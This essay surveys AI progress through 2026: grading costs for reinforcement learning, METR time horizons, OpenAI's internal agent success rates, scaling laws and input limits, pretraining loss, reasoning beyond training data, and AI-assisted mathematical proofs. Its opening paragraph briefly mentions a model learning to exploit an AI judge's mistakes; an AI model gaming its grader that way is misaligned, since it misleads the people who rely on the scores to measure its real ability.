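Training a model by reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts, and each one needs a score. Grading a million attempts is cheap if a program can check each answer in a second, as it often can in mathematics or coding. It costs $50 million if each answer takes half an hour from an expert who earns $100 an hour. An AI judge costs much less than the experts, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

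Some work can't be scored reliably, however much is spent on grading it. A company that enters a new market may wait years for the result, and even then nobody can be sure how much the decision contributed to it. AISI points to this difficulty in strategic decisions and in work that calls for aesthetic or intuitive judgement.

METR's November update included two tests of hard-to-grade work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects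 trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

The economic writer Benjamin Todd argues that sceptics have mistaken AI's weaker performance on hard-to-grade tasks for slower improvement. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he writes that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-grade ones but take longer. Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to others. Models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety have moved steadily closer to experts' ratings, and Todd extrapolates that the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In law, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in the Harvey benchmark in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. However, the two scores appear to come from different versions of the test.

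Some of Todd's other examples are weaker evidence of progress on hard-to-grade work. He cites a benchmark of "research taste" on which models design experiments, but it scores them by how well they do with limited compute, which a computer can measure. He also notes that books with substantial AI-written text bring in about 10% of book revenue, but sales are a poor guide to quality. Progress can be measured only on work that somebody has worked out how to grade, so models could be improving more slowly on the rest without any chart showing it.

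Still, models have improved on both the philosophical arguments and METR's evaluation designs, which are about as hard to grade as anything researchers have tested. That is hard to explain if models lack an ability that more training can't supply. It fits better with models lagging by some years on hard-to-grade work, though two or three tests are too few to estimate the lag with confidence.

### Whether tidy tests predict real work

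METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project, while an experienced employee draws on past conversations and familiarity with the code. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI did worse on METR's messier tasks, and its results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) also reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, because of poor code quality or a failure to follow the project's conventions.

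Field tests drop the fixed task altogether. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a vending machine business and failed to make a profit. AI Village gives teams of agents open-ended assignments such as raising money for a charity. AISI cites both as showing surprising weaknesses in realistic settings. However, both began in 2025 with models several generations behind today's, so they are weak evidence of what a current model would do. In Epoch AI's more recent trial, Hong tested six models on the staff's own work, and none met the standard for employees.

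The most detailed figures come from inside OpenAI, in the company's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
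| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 worth of compute a day.

These success rates are far below what METR's chart would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% reliability time horizon on real internal work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and Faisal gives his figure for Google as about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR hadn't published horizons for all the models Naam needed, so he converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark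 index into time horizons, which adds some uncertainty.

Agents can finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks and still have an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The March figures give 51 and 13 minutes. On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and 16 minutes is well outside the range they cover. Staff also gave the agents more complex work as the year went on, which would hide some of the improvement.

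Naam lists the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would help to explain why the 80% figure is so low. In the earlier example, the 50% horizon was 16 hours and the 80% horizon was four. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible for anyone, the 50% horizon would fall to about 11 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to one hour. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, which managers can't do. Impossible tasks may therefore explain part of Naam's gap, though they would have to make up a large share of the tasks to account for a factor of 33.

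There is also good evidence that progress on tests carries over into work. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on the shorter tasks in seven months, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen steeply. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A program's speed is easy to measure, so this shows little about work whose quality is harder to judge.

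Higher test scores therefore predict that a model will be more useful at work, but they are a poor guide to how much of a job it can do alone. AI that is reliable only half the time is also worth much more in some jobs than in others. Suppose an employee gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. With a 46% success rate, this saves time on average only if checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. Testing a program automatically may take seconds, but checking a legal argument or a research plan can take nearly as long as writing one, so the same success rate may save the employee no time.

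## How far larger neural networks can go

AI's scores on games, software tasks and freelance projects have risen partly because developers built larger neural networks and trained them on more data. Whether scores can keep rising depends on how much each further increase in size and data improves them, how long developers can pay for those increases, and how much models can improve by other means.

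### Why size and data help

Predicting text often takes more than memory. A small network can learn that a number follows "17 × 24 =" and can memorise a few common products. To predict products that weren't in its training data, a network needs something that works like multiplication. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes training as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. Replacing a table of a million products with the rule for multiplying saves space, and the same rule predicts products that aren't in the table. More parameters let a network hold more rules of this kind, and more data help it separate real patterns from coincidences.

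The improvement is regular enough to put in a formula, known as a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this one:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale those two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

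The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table starts there, and each later row multiplies both numbers by ten. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so each later row needs 100 times the compute of the row above.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
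| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1.722 |

Each successive hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, first by about 0.12, then 0.06, then 0.03.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. For similar compute, the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better.

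The formula is less reliable for predicting where improvement ends. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data in 2024, fitted the formula again and estimated E at about 1.82. If they are right, no amount of compute would reduce the loss to the 1.752 in the third row.

### The argument that progress must stall

These numbers lead to the argument that progress must stall well short of AGI. Each improvement requires more resources than the last, developers cannot keep increasing data, chips, electricity and money at the present rate, and no other source of improvement is large enough to make up the difference. Many researchers have reached a similar conclusion, including the 76% in a 2025 survey who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

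Returns clearly diminish when measured in loss, but we can infer little about ability from that. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step in a hard problem, and a better model gives it a probability of 50% rather than 1%. The loss on that token falls by ln 50, or 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0039, about a thirtieth of the first fall in the table. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's team also expected small improvements in loss to bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

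Long tasks magnify small improvements too. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of attempts. At 99.5% it finishes 61%. Halving the error rate might therefore be extremely valuable, even if it is also extremely expensive.

### Text, chips, electricity and money

The best-known estimate of how far the inputs can grow is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They concluded that the compute used to train the largest models, which was growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate to 2030. That would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest limit, since chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ operations and data about 2 × 10³⁰.

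The compute used to train the largest models was still growing about fourfold a year in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 25 times as many as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. Companies seldom publish these figures, so estimates for newer models are less certain.

Training text could run short before electricity. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for poor quality and repeated training on the same text. The true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. They calculated that this stock was enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected around 2028. By 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

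To go further, developers need images, video, private records or synthetic data, meaning data that models produce. Models can produce enough synthetic data, but ensuring quality is harder. Sam Altman said in early 2024 that OpenAI's models wrote about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. However, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models, they gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data. Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping only the output that proves correct, so synthetic data help least with work that is hard to verify.

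The supply of chips has kept pace. Sevilla's team expected that factories could supply AI training with the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents, although companies also use those to run models for customers. New generations of chips arrive in steps. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects data centres to install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems only in 2029, although Nvidia announced them for 2027.

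The projected run for 2030 would draw about 6 gigawatts, or 53 terawatt-hours over a year, a little over 1% of the electricity the United States uses. Supplying that total is less difficult than building enough power plants and lines in the right places within a few years. Sevilla's team thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were plausible by 2030. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the completion of the first 1-gigawatt sites for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, which would reach the bottom of that range well before 2030. But if the largest systems of 2028 to 2030 draw closer to 2 gigawatts than 6, pretraining might use only about 900 times GPT-4's compute.

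Money looks like the firmest limit. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips provide 35% more compute per dollar each year, the cost of the largest training run nearly triples annually. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has projected that models two generations beyond GPT-4 will cost about $10 billion. At that rate, the cost would reach about $770 billion four years later.

Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters had predicted $90 billion by the end of that year. Companies with that income can pay for a $10 billion training run, but not for one that costs several times their annual revenue. Compute growth therefore has to slow around 2030 unless revenue rises roughly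 tenfold again. The premise about inputs holds for the 2030s, but Epoch AI's projection for this decade still looks reasonable.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning was the largest new source of improvement after 2023, but Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that it uses compute inefficiently. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

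Information theory makes the comparison exact. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

H is at most 1 bit, when p is one half, and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 1%. In pretraining, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits. Ord put the disadvantage of reinforcement learning at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The disadvantage grows as tasks get longer, which is a problem for training models on month-long projects.

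However, some bits are more useful for training than others. Most of the 28,000 bits concern incidental choices of wording, while the single bit from a graded attempt concerns whether the reasoning worked. A model that learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining may need few such bits to learn to use it.

Ord also inferred from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the improvement from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Still, the gains do continue. Microsoft AI (2026) describes "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" for its model MAI-Thinking-1, which means that multiplying training by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. Microsoft measured these gains on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

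The boost may also have been temporary. Reinforcement learning began with a tiny share of the compute, so companies could scale it up far faster than their total budgets. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that Grok 4 had nearly reached that point, and that if the extra speed ended soon, the boost would bring later progress forward by less than a year in total.

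The extra speed has lasted longer than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew 90% faster after April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar acceleration on three measures but none on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the exception is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the acceleration.

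In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company then continued at its new rate. Todd likewise found the industry still on the faster trend in October 2026. So far this looks more like a lasting change of speed than a single jump, though Anthropic's record at the new rate is short.

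Longer thinking has a different drawback, because it must be paid for again with every question. On the first ARC benchmark, OpenAI's o3 gained only about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord has argued that some models' hourly costs are approaching those of human workers. If costs rise faster than the length of task a model can complete, the increase in task length partly reflects higher spending. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* recommends comparing the two growth rates, and argues that most of the improvement has not come from higher spending. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling by around 90% a year. At that rate, a method that costs ten times too much would become affordable in about a year.

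### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures this loss on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the three models assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, as a geometric mean. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

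Pretraining loss seemed to plateau for a long time before it began to fall quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling law, however, each year's fall should be smaller than the last when compute grows steadily.

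Part of the change could come from the measurement. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the set of held-out code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss per token. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so they would predict code better. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark with 546 kinds of English text and code because a model's loss on one kind may not carry over to others.

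In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the objection about code by measuring the losses of 19 models that anyone can download on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were closely correlated, and the choice between them hardly changed the results. This makes the focus on code less worrying, but it can't rule out a problem with OpenAI's own small sample.

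In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for a real acceleration. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to much more compute. The bend in METR's chart comes at about the time of a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman had described as the product of two years' research. If this is right, the steep fall came from a backlog of research and should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

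Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five to six months. If the fast period only made up for the slow one, the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.06 a year, is a better guide, and the same fall would take 12 to 16 months.

On either account, the flat years did not mark the limit of what larger networks could do. Raschka (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute rather than dates. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. If it came mainly from more compute, returns may be diminishing just as the scaling law predicts.

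### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped discover scaling laws in 2020. In a reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of capability.

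| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

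Kaplan adds that a company can change its loss by altering the training recipe or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to the loss, but Kaplan fears that this would push them towards riskier reinforcement learning.

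Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among downloadable reasoning models, the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the improvement (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. The leading companies' private models may differ, but these data suggest that methods other than larger pretraining runs can contribute substantially.

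### Better algorithms and slower spending

Better algorithms depend less on bigger budgets than any other source of improvement. In the scaling law, a better training method lowers A and B or raises the exponents, so the same compute gives a lower loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. They imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, equivalent to having about three or four times as much compute each year.

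Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and AI may speed up the research. But if companies stop building larger models, they also lose some of the benefit of better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, a method saves a tenth of the compute in a small run but three quarters in a run 100,000 times larger.

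These estimates suggest that progress would slow if money ran short around 2030. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, developers gain the equivalent of 12 times the compute annually. At that rate, a hundredfold gain, enough to halve the reducible loss in the table for Chinchilla, takes a little under two years. If only algorithms improved, it would take just over four years, or longer if the best new methods helped only in models too expensive to train.

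## Whether neural networks can reason beyond their training data

More compute and better algorithms help a network find patterns in its data. According to an old objection, reasoning about anything new requires more than finding patterns, so a network of any size will fail on problems that differ enough from its training examples.

### Systematicity and a toy language

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case that a neural network is systematic only by accident, unless it implements a symbolic system. They called thought systematic because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A symbolic system has this property automatically, since it builds both thoughts by combining the same parts under the same rule. A neural network might have it, but someone could equally well train a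 network that represents the first thought and cannot represent the second.

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the objection into an experiment. Their SCAN (2018) is a toy language of about 21,000 commands, which a network has to translate into actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| run after walk twice | WALK WALK RUN |
| walk around left | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK |

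After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but held back every longer command that contained "jump". A person who learns what "jump" means can follow "jump twice" at once. The best network got 1.2% of these commands right. When the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

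In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a reply in *Nature* to their own earlier result. They trained a network on a long series of tiny languages that used the same words with different meanings. Before each question, the network saw a few examples from the current language. Memorising what a word meant was useless, so training rewarded learning meanings from the examples and combining them. In a test with invented words such as "dax", 25 people gave the right answer 81% of the time and the network 82%, and they made similar kinds of mistake. On SCAN, the network's error rate was below 1% on the "jump" test, but it still failed completely on the longer sequences.

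Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that this network is systematic only because its makers trained it to be. That is a fair objection if the goal is to explain why the human mind is systematic, as theirs was. For AGI, what matters is how far the acquired ability extends, and here it did not extend to greater lengths. Large language models may get similar training from ordinary text, since documents constantly introduce new names and terms and then use them in new combinations.

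### The claim that networks only interpolate

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks interpolate, or fill in between the examples they have seen, and fail outside them. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it answered 1110. It failed because the training rule changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The last input was always 0, so the connections from it never changed, and what the network learned about the other digits did not transfer to the last.

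Modern neural networks that classify new images correctly are extrapolating, not just interpolating, in the mathematical sense. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed in 2021 that when data have hundreds of dimensions, as images do, a new example almost never lies between the training examples.

There is good evidence that models do worse on less familiar problems. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the same letter-by-letter procedure works for both.

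### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested where reasoning models break down, using four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with limits on who may be left with whom. Models made 25 attempts at each puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

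On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models produced shorter reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, barely helped.

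Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the failures came from flaws in the test. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet models scored zero for not solving it. The largest Hanoi puzzles had solutions too long for the token limit. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the 15-disc solution, models wrote it correctly.

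The token limit explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit allows, but ten discs take only about 10,000. A small chance of error on each move may explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle in 97% of attempts with five discs, 36% with ten and 0.03% with 13. The collapse looks sudden because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc.

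Neither reply accounts for the results on small River Crossing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Apple's team suggested that the model's training data contained few River Crossing puzzles of that size. This is the most telling result in the paper, and it supports the looser version of Marcus's claim, at least for the models of early 2025.

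### What one pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, working on all the tokens in parallel, to produce the next token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. The class includes multiplying two numbers. Most theorists believe, but no one has proved, that it excludes some simple problems in which each step depends on the last, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps.

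In principle, writing out the steps before answering removes this limit, because the model reads what it has already written. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap per pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input (as its square or cube, for instance), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

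### New mathematics in 2026

AI models' results in research mathematics suggest that they can do more than rearrange what people already know. The three lower tiers of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contain 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The leading models solved under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and the best score reached 94% by September 2026.

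Older FrontierMath scores are hard to interpret because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, but leaked answers don't seem to explain its models' success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in 2025 were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Still, people had already solved every FrontierMath problem, so the benchmark is better evidence of skill than of original insight.

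The clearest case of AI finding an idea without help comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two junctions on a map with n junctions, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without substantial improvement, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, but the result matters because theorists had used the hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

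An Anthropic employee asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found an algorithm that makes the problem easier, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method of multiplying matrices so that it performs only the operations needed for the desired entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it and derived further consequences. They connected it to 3SUM and shortest paths through known reductions, which translate one problem into another. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

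The main ingredients were in the literature, so a sceptic could call this recombination. But much human mathematics is recombination in the same sense, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix formulas and failed.

Another result from October is harder to describe that way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's report that OpenAI released several hundred proofs at once, most of them from a single prompt. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to improve. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years. She says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and that the paper is almost unreadable without AI help. However,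 the release lists only successes, so it doesn't show how often the AI fails, and people chose the problems.

How much people contributed to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is disputed. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a $1 million Millennium Prize depends on whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found such a singularity in September. The search took about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

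Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a rival proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all allegations. Choosing an approach can be the hardest part of such a proof. If the agents started from a promising one, their success is better evidence that they can carry out a plan than that they can produce original insights.

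### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove it but found a related result in the attempt. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof, published in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

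In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for trying the same thing on the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude astonished him dozens of times, and singles out one suggestion about how long to make a chain of operations at the core of the argument.

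Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have produced it alone. He also says that, as far as he has heard, it introduces no new techniques. Alpöge's account supports the claim that Claude needed guidance, but it also suggests that Claude did more than carry out instructions, since some of the ideas that surprised an expert came from Claude. It is too early to judge whether the techniques are new, because the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians have barely begun to understand it.

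*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on 23 November. The success therefore did not depend on one unusually good partnership.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof must give people insight, which the AI-generated ones do not. That would be a serious loss for mathematics, but it doesn't show that models can't get beyond what people already know, because nobody had been able to establish these results before by any kind of proof.

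### Whether the ability carries over to other work

Marcus's more important point is that Alpöge and Claude relied on checking tools that have no equivalent in biology or business. They used Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

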